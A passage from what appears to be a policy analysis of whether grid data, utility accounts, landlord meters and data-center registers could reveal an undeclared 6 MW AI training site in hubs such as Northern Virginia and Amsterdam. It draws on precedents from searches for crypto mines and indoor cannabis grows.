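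Forecast errors are smaller but still large compared with 6 MW. In the heat wave of July 2026, PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, forecast a peak of 166,304 MW for July 2, according to the power company Vistra. S&P Global reported an estimated record of 168,158 MW. If both figures are for the same day and count load the same way, the forecast was 1,854 MW, or 1.1%, too low. They may not count load the same way, because PJM was also paying customers to cut their use by about 6.1 GW that day. Whether the total includes those cuts changes it by about a thousand times the load of the 6 MW reference site.

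We use 1% as a convenient working value for the error, although one hot day doesn't establish the average. The table applies this value to totals of different sizes, assuming S = 6 MW and hourly readings with independent errors.

| Total | Load (MW) | σ at 1% (MW) | Hourly readings needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, morning of July 22, 2026 | 99,984 | 1,000 | 500,000 (57 years) |
| Dominion zone, same morning | 17,448 | 174 | 15,200 (21 months) |
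| Dominion's data-center customers, 2025 peak | 4,000 | 40 | 800 (33 days) |
| City of Amsterdam, 2023 peak | 1,180 | 12 | 70 (3 days) |
| Data centers in Mecklenburg County, Virginia | 519 | 5 | 14 |
| A substation serving 100 MW | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The search is hopeless in PJM's total, but 33 days for Dominion's data-center customers sounds practical. The time needed could be even shorter, because data centers respond less to the weather than homes do. If σ were 0.5% instead of 1%, the analyst would need only 200 readings, or about eight days, on each side.

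Those times are correct only if hourly load errors are independent, and they are not. A forecast that is too low at two o'clock is usually too low at three, so the second reading adds little information. If ρ is the correlation between one hour's error and the next, the number of readings needed rises by a factor of about (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.9, that factor is 19, so the 33 days for Dominion's data-center customers become 21 months and the three days for Amsterdam become 55 days.

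Meter error is a smaller problem. Standards for utility billing meters define accuracy classes such as 0.2 and 0.5, which allow errors of up to 0.2% or 0.5% under specified conditions. If every meter behind a 4 GW total read 0.2% too high, the total would be off by 8 MW, more than the site's load. If the 4 GW were instead split equally among 451 data centers, each with one meter and an independent error of 0.2%, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.4 MW. A constant error also cancels when the analyst compares the same meters before and after a step.

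### How quickly ordinary growth adds another site

Averaging over a longer period reduces random error, but it also gives the hub more time to grow. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, CBRE recorded capacity growth of 37.3% in Northern Virginia, 43.7% in Dallas, 23.0% in Frankfurt, 11.2% in Singapore and 11.3% in Amsterdam.

CBRE counted 602.8 MW of data-center capacity in Phoenix at the end of 2024. Its *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives 807.3 MW a year later, and its count for mid-2026 was 1,069.2 MW. From these counts, Phoenix added an average of 0.85 MW a day over the 18 months.

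| Hub | Capacity added per year (MW) | Days to add 5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 1,136 | 1.6 |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 380 | 4.8 |
| Phoenix | 312 | 5.9 |
| Frankfurt | 229 | 8 |
| Singapore | 83 | 22 |
| Amsterdam | 64 | 28 |

Load can grow more slowly than capacity because tenants take time to fill new halls. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) projects that billing demand will rise from 4,149 MW in 2025 to 4,753 MW in 2026. That is 1.65 MW a day, so ordinary growth would add the reference site's 6 MW in 3.6 days. Amsterdam's peak load rose by 303 MVA in four years, or 6 MVA every 29 days. Some of that rise may come from the addition of Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, to the grid study.

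In the 33-day comparison in Northern Virginia, the midpoints of the two periods are 33 days apart. Over that time, Dominion's data-center load would have grown by about 55 MW, nine times the site's load. An analyst could estimate this growth and subtract it, but the estimate would have to be accurate to within 11% just to keep the error below 6 MW.

Past growth can't predict demand that accurately. Dominion's billing demand rose by 494 MW in 2021, 465 MW in 2022, 416 MW in 2023 and 401 MW in 2024. The company then forecast a rise of 604 MW for 2026, partly because new transmission lines would end a shortage of grid capacity in Loudoun County. A projection based on the 2024 pace would have been wrong by 6 MW after 11 days of 2026. New capacity also arrives unevenly. CBRE's count for Northern Virginia rose by 142 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than twice that in the second.

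The test comes closer to working in Amsterdam. The city's load would grow by less than 1 MVA during the three-day comparison, which assumes independent errors. Over the more realistic 55 days, it would grow by about 11 MVA, nearly twice the site's load, but an analyst who knew the growth trend to within 25% could reduce the resulting error to 3 MVA. A grid operator with good hourly data might therefore notice an extra 6 MW in Amsterdam, though the annual national statistics would not reveal it.

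All of this assumes that the site reaches full load at once. According to *Data Center Forecasting*, cloud companies usually take three to five years to grow into their capacity and colocation providers five to seven, while cryptocurrency miners take about one. A site that filled up over a year would add only 16 kilowatts a day. If a training site took over a hall from a tenant that had drawn the same power, the total would not change, and a step test would miss it.

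### What grid operators do notice

Grid operators can see data centers in the hub's total electricity use when many of them change load at the same time. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load in Virginia dropped off the grid at once, and a similar event followed on February 17, 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) describes dozens of data centers disconnecting abruptly and operators taking emergency action.

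The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in Ashburn, in the middle of the hub. The voltage dipped as the line failed and automatic equipment tried to reconnect it. Data centers protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries and then to generators. An engineer writing in Power Magazine points out that each building's equipment did what its owner wanted, and the computers kept running. But thousands of these switches suddenly reduced demand on the grid. Voltage rose, which led more data centers to switch over.

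Dominion's slides show load in its zone falling from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW within a minute. The drop of 3,869 MW equals the load of about 645 reference sites. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.092 hertz. Customers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

The drop in load was large enough to detect without statistics, but the published figures for its size differ by 290 MW, the load of about 48 reference sites at 6 MW each. PJM's total fell by 3,779 MW, while Dominion lists losses of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW, which add up to 4,069 MW. Dominion calls its findings preliminary, and the measurements may cover slightly different moments. Still, a single small site's contribution was well inside the uncertainty when the operators studied the biggest event of its kind on their grid.

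Grid frequency is even less useful for finding one site. If a 3,800 MW change moved it by about 0.09 hertz, a 6 MW change would move it by roughly 0.00014 hertz, far less than its routine variation of hundredths of a hertz. AI training can make a site's load rise and fall rapidly as its chips compute and pause in step, but swings of a few megawatts are also too small to detect in a hub's total.

### From the hub total to a single substation

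A hub total can reveal large changes. Suppose an analyst had 30 independent daily readings on each side of a step in a 4 GW load, with σ at 1%. Even if the analyst removed growth perfectly, the smallest step that would meet the detection threshold is 31 MW, equivalent to about five reference sites starting up together. A normal-looking total in Northern Virginia is therefore no evidence that the reference site is absent. Growth produces a 6 MW rise twice a week, so an unexplained rise of that size isn't evidence of the site either.

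At a substation, where the grid steps voltage down for a group of customers, the same 6 MW is a much larger part of the total. The table's figure of one reading for a 100 MW substation is too low, because fluctuations cancel out less among a few customers than among hundreds. But 13 independent hourly readings on each side would be enough even if σ were 5%. Growth also interferes less, because a substation may go months without a new customer, and the utility has usually planned for any that connect.

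Grid companies already need data at this level. Gemeente Amsterdam and Liander forecast load station by station, because spare capacity in the west of the city cannot serve customers in the east. After the July 2026 event, Dominion's engineers could tell from the damaged line's records that one data center had fed current back into that line three times, which the zone's total could not have shown.

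Such an event could also help classify a load. A 6 MW load that disappeared from a substation at 7:56 and came back within half an hour very likely had backup power and voltage-sensitive equipment. That would fit a data center, but also a hospital or a chip factory.

The main obstacle is getting access to the consumption data. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament in a written answer that grid operators have data on their customers' consumption, but that each company's figures are confidential and go only to supervisory authorities. A domestic regulator might qualify as a supervisory authority, but a foreign inspectorate would need the treaty to give it the right to see the figures.

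With access, the analyst could replace the step test with a subtraction, which also works for a site that has been running for years. Subtracting the metered loads of all declared data centers and other known users from the substation's total should leave only small line losses. On a 100 MW substation, a 0.2% meter error is 0.2 MW, so an unexplained 6 MW would be obvious. But the analyst must decide which customers count as known, and the reference site is probably one of them.

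## Going down to the meter and the customer account

A 6 MW load almost certainly has an account with a utility, so a verifier with legal access could look for the reference site in the utility's customer records instead of inferring its presence from total load. An account gives a name, an address and a history of readings. This works well if the site has its own meter, but badly if it is inside someone else's building.

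### Who measures what

Utilities measure the same electricity several times on its way to the user. At a substation, instruments send readings to the control room every few seconds so operators can keep the equipment within its limits. Several medium-voltage lines, called feeders, leave the substation, and the utility usually measures the current on each. Along a feeder, smaller transformers lower the voltage for a street or a row of shops, and many of these transformers have no meter. The last measurement is at the customer's meter, which the utility uses for billing.

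The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between utilities.

| Point of measurement | What the reading covers | Usual interval | Who normally sees it | Reference site's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Every customer it serves | Seconds | Control room, grid planners | 6% of a 100 MW substation |
| Feeder | Customers on one line | Seconds to minutes | Control room, grid planners | 46% of a 13 MW feeder |
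| Customer's meter | One account | 15 to 60 minutes | Utility's billing staff, the customer | All of it, if the site has its own account |
| Landlord's submeter | One tenant | Set by the landlord | Landlord, the tenant | All of it |

The 13 MW in the feeder row assumes a 12.5-kilovolt line carrying 600 amperes. At 34.5 kilovolts, the same current carries 36 MW, and the site's share falls to 17%. A utility might also give a 6 MW customer its own feeder, and the feeder and the customer's meter would then show nearly the same load.

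Readings every 15 minutes can show that a load is steady, but not what the computers are doing. The power swings of AI training last seconds, so a 15-minute average smooths them out. Engineers could install a faster recorder at the customer's connection, but they would need a reason to choose that customer.

The utility's staff can see all these readings except the landlord's. Anyone else needs a legal basis to see them, and the rules tend to be stricter for readings that identify a customer more closely. For example, grid companies publish regional totals every hour, but Dutch operators keep individual companies' figures confidential.

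### One account among a few dozen

Suppose an analyst asks a utility for every account with an average load above 3 MW and a load factor above 0.85. If the reference site has its own meter, it will be in the results whether the hub has 600 MW of data centers or 6,000 MW, because the query compares each account with fixed thresholds. A larger hub will probably have more matching accounts, but they don't make the site's own readings harder to see.

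The number of data-center accounts can be small. Dominion Energy has 2.8 million customers in Virginia, but *Data Center Forecasting* lists only 54 data-center customers, seven of which account for 72% of the demand. If the same split applied to the 4.2 GW that the company forecast for 2025, those seven would draw about 3,020 MW, or 430 MW each on average, and the other 47 would draw about 1,180 MW, or 25 MW each.

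The reference site would be about a quarter of the average size in the group of 47. Its size alone would not attract attention, but an official could read a list of 54 names in a few minutes.

The utility has little reason to study its smaller data-center customers individually. Dominion Energy forecasts demand separately for its seven largest or fastest-growing data-center customers and combines the rest in a single group. The site would be 0.5% of that group, well within forecasting error. Someone would have to go back to the individual billing records to find it.

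A single customer can also have more than one building. JoJack counts 451 data centers in Virginia, and although electric cooperatives serve some of them, many of Dominion's 54 customers must have several each. The list would leave out a site that the utility had classified as a warehouse or a factory. It also leaves out the tenants of colocation buildings, who buy their power from a landlord.

### The landlord's meter

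A colocation building might have 60 MW of IT capacity and ten tenants. One tenant is the reference site, whose computers draw 5 MW. The other nine tenants' computers draw 40 MW in total. With a PUE of 1.2, the utility's meter registers 54 MW, and the site accounts for 6 MW of that, or 11%.

The utility's only customer here is the landlord, a well-known data-center company that pays its bills. Nothing in the account is unusual, and the utility may not have the tenants' names.

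The meter would probably show the site's arrival. If the site moved into an empty hall, the building's load would rise from 48 to 54 MW. Even if forecast errors for a single building were as large as 5%, or 2.4 MW, three independent readings before the arrival and three after would meet the threshold used for the hub totals. But a 6 MW rise usually just means the landlord has found a tenant. If the site replaced a tenant whose computers had drawn 4 MW, the increase at the meter would be only 1.2 MW.

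Other features of the bill are no more helpful. If the building's load factor was 0.90 before the site arrived, adding a perfectly steady 6 MW would raise it to 0.91. Cooling also varies with the weather. If the PUE rose from 1.15 in winter to 1.25 in summer, the metered load would rise by 4.5 MW, three quarters of the site's load, with no change in the computing.

A verifier would therefore need the landlord's records as well as the utility's. Landlords commonly meter each tenant's power to bill for it, but they often cannot see what the tenant's computers are running. Their records would narrow the search from a 54 MW building to a named tenant with a 5 MW load, which is as much detail as the utility could provide for a site with its own account.

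Malaysia has had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Some landlords of houses and shops keep the electricity account in their own name, and a few of their tenants have mined cryptocurrency with stolen power. In The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026), the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, urges landlords to transfer the account to the tenant, because some innocent landlords face arrears of hundreds of thousands of ringgit. Eight months later, Yahya's *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* (2026) still reported claims of that size against landlords.

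Transferring the account works for a shop with one tenant but would be harder in a colocation building, where all ten tenants share the cooling, backup generators and grid connection. A regulator could more easily require the landlord to hand over a list of tenants and their metered use.

### Searches for cryptocurrency mines

The closest precedent for this search is the efforts of several governments to find unreported cryptocurrency mines. Miners run racks of specialized computers, competing to solve numerical puzzles that earn them coins. Like an AI training site, a mine uses a lot of electricity for the size of its building, and its load is nearly constant.

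Malaysia has published the most detailed results. The state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found 14,489 crypto-mining premises between 2020 and 2025 and lost RM5.14 billion (over US$1 billion) to electricity theft, mostly for mining, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). Between 2022 and July 2026, the authorities seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

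TNB looks for sudden increases in demand and checks meters for tampering. Yunus and Yusof's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* describes a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises, which the utility uses to decide where to inspect. It then raids the premises jointly with the police, the tax authority and other agencies. TNB has also begun testing meters on the transformers that serve a street or a block.

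An investigator can detect theft with a transformer meter by the same subtraction an analyst could do at a substation. Suppose the transformer meter registers 400 kW, while the customers' meters add up to 340 kW. If the wires lose 10 kW as heat, the other 50 kW is going to someone who isn't paying for it, such as a miner, and the investigator can search the few dozen buildings on that transformer. If the miner paid for the power, the customers' meters would add up to 390 kW, and the wire losses would explain the remaining difference.

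The reference site pays its bill, so this method would not find it. Bitcoin mining is also legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains the power properly and pays taxes, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). TNB has a commercial reason to look for thieves because it loses money to each one it fails to find. The reference site would pay its utility about $4.2 million a year at an assumed price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, so the utility would have no such reason to ask questions.

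Smart meters, which send frequent readings to the utility, account for only part of Malaysia's results. They detected 5,133 thefts of all kinds from 2021 to 2025, with the annual number rising from 379 to 1,900. Fadillah attributes the rise to better technology, though more theft would also raise the number. Losses in these cases totaled RM41 million, or about RM8,000 each, compared with an average of about RM355,000 for the 14,489 premises. Either the smart meters mostly caught small thefts, or they caught thefts before the losses built up.

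Even the larger average is small compared with the reference site's electricity use. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, RM355,000 pays for about 710 MWh, which the site would use in five days.

Much of the Malaysian search doesn't use electricity records. Police fly drones to look for heat, carry handheld sensors and follow up neighbors' complaints about noise. Account names have misled investigators. In 85 cases, someone else had misused the identity or personal data of the person named on the account.

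Iran's figures are larger, but the individual mines are again small. *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the authorities seized more than 240,000 devices over three years, with an estimated total load of 800 MW. That is 3.3 kW per device, and the total equals the load of 133 reference sites. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reports another 7,556 devices from recent police operations, which would draw about 25 MW at the same rate.

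*Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, from the Iranian news agency WANA, reports 104 illegal mines in Tehran Province, with 1,465 devices and a combined load of about 3,359 kW. The average mine drew 32 kW, and all 104 together drew little more than half as much as the reference site.

Inspectors have found loads of around 32 kW, nearly 200 times smaller than the 6 MW reference site. This may be only somewhat encouraging for a verifier, because a 32 kW load stands out in an abandoned house or an empty shop but not in a factory. A 6 MW load likewise does not stand out in a data-center hub.

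ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that inspectors found some of the Iranian mines inside factories, running on the factories' subsidized grid connections. Of the Iranian cases, these are the most like a colocation tenant, because the building had a legitimate account and a plausible reason to use a lot of power. An Iranian official told Iran International that mines were hard to identify, especially in large industrial areas, and that help from the public had been crucial. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the authorities were offering rewards for tips.

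### Counting mines that pay their bills

In the United States, by contrast, most miners operated openly and bought their power, but the federal government didn't know where they all were or how much they used. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mining sites in 21 states. The maximum load was known for 101 of them and totaled 10,275 MW.

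EIA staff found these mining sites through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' answers to members of Congress, not through meter records. The agency says mines are difficult to identify among the country's millions of electricity customers, partly because they range from single workstations to huge data centers. They also move when they find cheaper power.

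Electricity data did help EIA confirm what it had learned elsewhere. Press articles and company reports connected miners to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. EIA then checked the plants' output and found it had risen sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived. An analyst who saw only the output would have known that something had changed, but not that mining was the cause.

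These mines pay for their power and use it steadily, so they resemble the reference site more closely than the Malaysian or Iranian mines do. However, the 101 sites average 102 MW, 17 times the size of the 6 MW reference site. Many also belong to companies that describe them to investors, while an undeclared site would have no such publicity. Some miners also shut down when electricity prices rise, and grid operators pay them to do so. A company in the middle of a training run would probably be less willing to stop.

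EIA planned to fill the gaps with a compulsory monthly survey from February to July 2024, but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still used the list of 137 sites and warned that EIA's map was not a complete inventory. That is a weak result, given that the miners were lawful businesses in an open economy, but it reflects EIA's limited access. A regulator that could search every utility's accounts might have done much better.

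### The Sacramento search

For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California helped police look for people growing cannabis indoors under lamps that use a lot of electricity. Several times a year, at the police's request, SMUD searched the records of all its 650,000 customers for high monthly use. Its analysts also examined hourly readings for patterns they associated with growing.

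SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the people suing SMUD. Some households may have appeared more than once, and some of the tips were presumably right, so 33,000 isn't a count of errors.

But there were errors. One plaintiff came under suspicion because of the electricity his medical equipment used, according to AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025). Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. The threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and fell steadily afterward, and each reduction would have brought in more ordinary homes.

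The plaintiffs argued that the program disproportionately harmed Asian residents. The evidence included text messages in which utility officials mentioned the ethnicity of people in high-use households. Even when a search starts with meter readings, people still decide which results to pass on.

In 2025, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the program broke a state law that protects the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. The law has an exception for investigations, but the court held that regular requests for everyone's data, with no report of a crime, were not an investigation. It dismissed a separate claim that the searches violated the California constitution. EFF interprets the ruling to mean that utilities in the state may no longer give police customer data without evidence to support suspicion of a particular crime.

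The case matters here even though none of the six hubs is in California and the state's rule doesn't bind a treaty body. In searching for the reference site, a verifier would likewise ask for many customers' data, without suspecting any one of them, and hope to find a pattern. A treaty or national law would have to authorize that explicitly, or the verifier could lose its access in court.

The reference site uses about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours a month, more than 600 times SMUD's 2014 threshold, so false alarms would come from other businesses rather than households. Limiting the search to large commercial accounts would exclude nearly all customers and protect most people's privacy.

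### How many lawful sites a test would flag

Suppose a regulator in Virginia could search every utility's accounts for steady loads between 3 and 10 MW, and the search flagged every such load and nothing else. The data include one reference site, which has its own meter.

The number of lawful sites in that range is not public, so this example assumes that a third of Virginia's 451 data centers are between 3 and 10 MW. The test would then flag about 150 of them. The example also assumes that it flags 50 other businesses with flat loads, such as the paper mills and hospital campuses that Koopmanschap and Barten mention, for a total of 200 lawful sites.

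The test therefore produces 201 flags, of which 200 are false alarms. With L lawful sites and H undeclared training sites among the flags, the share of false alarms is:

L ÷ (L + H) = 200 ÷ 201 = 99.5%

The base rate is 1 in 201, meaning that one of every 201 sites that look the same under the test is a site being sought. The result depends very little on the assumed number of lawful sites and somewhat more on the number of undeclared ones.

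| Lawful sites flagged | Undeclared training sites flagged | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 400 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 10 | 95.2% |

The test is still useful. Dominion alone has 2.8 million customers, and the test narrows them to about 200. It flags only about 0.007% of lawful customers, but there are so many of them, and so few undeclared sites, that almost every flag is wrong. An official who treated a flag as evidence of a violation would repeat Sacramento's mistake with companies instead of households.

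Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. If the number falls with size as a power law between those two points, roughly 480 to 1,700 data centers are between 3 and 10 MW. The estimate dates from 2023 and probably omits many company-owned and Chinese facilities. If a search flagged only the low figure of 480, and ten of those were undeclared sites, 98% of the flags would be false alarms, not counting any hospitals or paper mills that were also flagged.

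The test also misses the reference site if the site is a tenant in the 60 MW building, because the landlord's 54 MW account is far above the upper limit. If the site were equally likely to have its own meter or to be behind a landlord's, the test would have a 50% chance of flagging it. Raising the limit to 100 MW would include the landlord's account, but also those of many other large data centers. The regulator would then have to ask each landlord about its tenants.

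Some of the 200 lawful sites would already have declared their AI chips, so the regulator could cross them off. If 50 had declared, 150 would remain, and 99.3% of the alarms would still be false. Most of those 150 would have no AI chips to declare, so a treaty's register would have no entry for them.

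## Checking the registers, surveys and permits that apply in each hub

A general register of data centers could clear many of the lawful sites that a treaty's register of AI hardware leaves out. Governments and grid companies in the six hubs keep several records that partly serve this purpose, though they were created to save energy, forecast demand or divide up the cost of new power lines. Each record has its own reporting threshold, the size above which a site must register or report.

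### Thresholds in the six hubs

The table compares each threshold with the reference site, which has 5 MW of IT capacity and draws 6 MW at the meter.

| Hub | Record or rule | Threshold | Reference site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three American hubs | Form EIA-872, a proposed federal survey | 1 MW of IT capacity | Above |
| All three American hubs | Proposed grid reliability standard | 50 MW, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more | Below |
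| Northern Virginia | PJM's large-load registry | 50 MW of peak demand | Below |
| Northern Virginia | Dominion's GS-5 rate class | 25 MW | Below |
| Dallas | Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Below |
| Phoenix | Apparently no statewide rule | – | – |
| Frankfurt and Amsterdam | EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of installed IT power | Above |
| Frankfurt | German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW of connected load | Above |
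| Amsterdam | Dutch energy-saving reports | 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year | Above |
| Singapore | Government allocation of new capacity | Decided by application | Covered if it adds new capacity |
| Singapore | Electrical installation license | 45 kilovolt-amperes | Above |

The low thresholds come mostly from energy-saving laws and statistical surveys, which cover small sites because together they use a lot of power. The high thresholds come from grid companies, which are concerned with customers big enough to disturb the grid or need new transmission lines. The reference site has ten times the IT capacity at which EU reporting begins, but only about an eighth of the load that PJM would register.

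A tenant's site can push its landlord's building over a registry threshold. In the earlier example, the 60 MW colocation building's draw rose from 48 MW to 54 MW when the reference site moved in, crossing the 50 MW threshold. If the building were a new customer, PJM's registry would then list the building but not the tenant.

### The proposed federal survey

The most useful American record for this search would be Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, but it is not yet in use. EIA, the federal agency that counted cryptocurrency mines, proposed the survey on November 27, 2026, and is accepting public comments until January 26, 2027. It plans to run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, at about 8.7 hours of paperwork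 each.

EIA's figure of 1,400 is plausible but hard to check. Virginia's 451 data centers would make up almost a third of it if they were all above 1 MW. With the same power-law assumption as before, the worldwide estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite implies between 1,800 and 6,300 data centers above 1 MW, so EIA's figure would be 22% to 77% of the world total. An analyst therefore could not use the expected number of forms to work out how many sites had failed to file.

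Whether a survey covers a site that occupies only one hall depends on how it defines a data center. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren about its pilot studies, EIA (2026) defined a data center as a dedicated building, or a "delineated" part of one, that mainly houses servers and their supporting equipment. The proposed survey keeps that definition and adds campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of an article from the legal-news site JD Supra. The reference site could therefore count as a data center in its own right even if it rented a hall. But the landlord might file one form for the whole building, which would report only the building's total and not list the hall separately.

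In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies to test its questionnaire rather than to take a census, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that operate data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. If each company described only one, the pilots would cover fewer than half as many data centers as Virginia alone has.

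The pilots covered topics including annual electricity use, on-site power generation, floor area, year of construction, type of data center, cooling, PUE and what EIA called "server metrics". Server metrics could help a verifier if they separated AI chips from ordinary processors, but the letter doesn't define them. To reduce the paperwork, EIA gave each site only some of the questions. It expected to finish these pilots and a second set in at least three more states by September 30. By late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results.

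Companies may not have to answer the new survey. EIA told Senator Warren in April that it was working toward a mandatory survey, but the November notice doesn't specify whether this one is mandatory or list its questions. EIA seems to have the power to require answers. A letter from Warren's office cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets EIA demand energy data from facilities that are major energy consumers.

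EIA has good reason to move slowly. Its abandoned 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners began under an emergency approval that skipped the usual public comment. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin-mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in federal court in Texas. The judge temporarily blocked the survey in February 2024, and within days EIA settled, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and start again with a normal comment period. Form EIA-872 is going through the normal process, which allows 60 days for comments on the proposal and another 30 while the White House budget office reviews it, so approval could come around the end of February 2027 at the earliest.

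### Why EIA's answers could not support an inspection

EIA would publish only totals from the new survey. According to Voltgrid News, the notice places the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Under that law, an agency that collects answers for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality may use them only for statistics, unless the company agrees to another use. The law expressly excludes regulatory and law-enforcement uses, and an official who knowingly discloses an answer risks up to five years in prison.

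A verifier could not lawfully obtain EIA's list of filers to compare with a utility's accounts, and EIA's staff could not lawfully pass on the name of a company they suspected of hiding something. On some compulsory surveys without this protection, EIA warns companies that other federal agencies may obtain their answers and use them for enforcement. The promise on the form therefore matters as much to a verifier as the threshold does. If Congress wanted one register to serve both purposes, it would have to write that into law, and companies might then answer less frankly.

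The totals are too coarse to reveal the reference site. According to one study mentioned by Voltgrid News, the country's hyperscale data centers alone use 82,000 GWh a year, and the site's 53 GWh would be less than 0.07% of that.

Reporting is also delayed. A site that opened in January 2027 would first be due to report in the 2028 survey. If the forms came back in mid-2028, the site would already have had time for six 90-day training runs. The gap would be much shorter under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which calls for updates at least every 90 days.

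### What the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act adds

A second federal record will come from utilities instead of data centers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, mainly a law about energy permits, passed the Senate 62 to 33 in November 2026. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) dates the signing to December 3. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Senate fact sheet saying that utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. 商傳媒 describes the same provision, saying that the act has EIA revise Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, to cover computing loads.

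Data centers are currently hard to see in these statistics. A Federal Register notice describes the monthly version of the form, which a sample of utilities and other electricity sellers fills out. The form divides sales into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so it combines sales to a data center with sales to other commercial or industrial customers.

The new category will still be a total for each utility. If Dominion's data-center customers average 3.6 GW, they use about 31,500 GWh a year, and the reference site would add 0.17%. But to produce that total, the utility has to decide which accounts are data centers. Its working list could be far more useful to a verifier than the total, because it would show each account separately, including small ones. A regulator with legal access to utility records could ask for that list directly. How complete it is will depend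 on the definition EIA adopts and on how carefully utilities check accounts they have on file as warehouses or offices.

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in the House in October, would go further. It would have EIA collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them and how much energy they use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). At the maximum rate, the fines would equal the cost of the reference site's chips, about $120 million, after four months. The bill is only a proposal, and disclosing the owner of a colocation building would not identify its tenants.

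### American grid registries and rate classes

In July 2026, the board of the grid operator PJM responded to a shortage of power plants by proposing a registry of new customers with at least 50 MW of peak demand. The registry would record each customer's location and service area, and whether it has its own power supply. From June 2027, PJM could cut power during a shortage to those without their own supply, according to Aton (2026) in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since approved the reporting requirement.

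A registry built to show how much power can be saved by switching off data centers does not need to include a 6 MW customer. Cutting the reference site's power would have reduced the load on PJM's grid on the morning of July 22 by less than 0.01%. Even for large sites, the planned entries would not show whether the computers were training AI, because that doesn't affect how much power an operator can save by switching them off.

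The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the technical rules for the continent's main transmission grids, has proposed a data-center standard with the same 50 MW threshold, but it would cover only sites that take power at 100 kilovolts or more. The reference site would fall below the voltage threshold too, because utilities normally supply a customer of its size from a medium-voltage feeder. These details come from 商傳媒, so a verifier should check them against NERC's filing.

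Dominion's new rate class, GS-5, starts at 25 MW and applies to customers with a load factor above 75%. Virginia's utility regulator approved it in November 2025 for use from January 2027. Customers in the class sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments, so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment built for a data center that never reaches its planned demand. The 47 smaller data-center customers on Dominion's list average about 25 MW, and many of them probably fall below the threshold. The reference site would stay in a class with other large businesses, so a list of GS-5 customers would not include it.

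In Texas, Senate Bill 6 of 2025 set rules for customers that ask to connect 75 MW or more, although the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Applicants must disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state and give details of their backup generators. An older Texas law created a register for cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Both thresholds are more than twelve times the reference site's load.

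The Texas comptroller publishes a list of data centers that qualify for a sales-tax exemption, including the owner, operator and occupant of each. To qualify, a project needs at least 100,000 square feet and $200 million of investment, so a 5 MW site would probably be too small. Companies also join the list only if they want the tax break.

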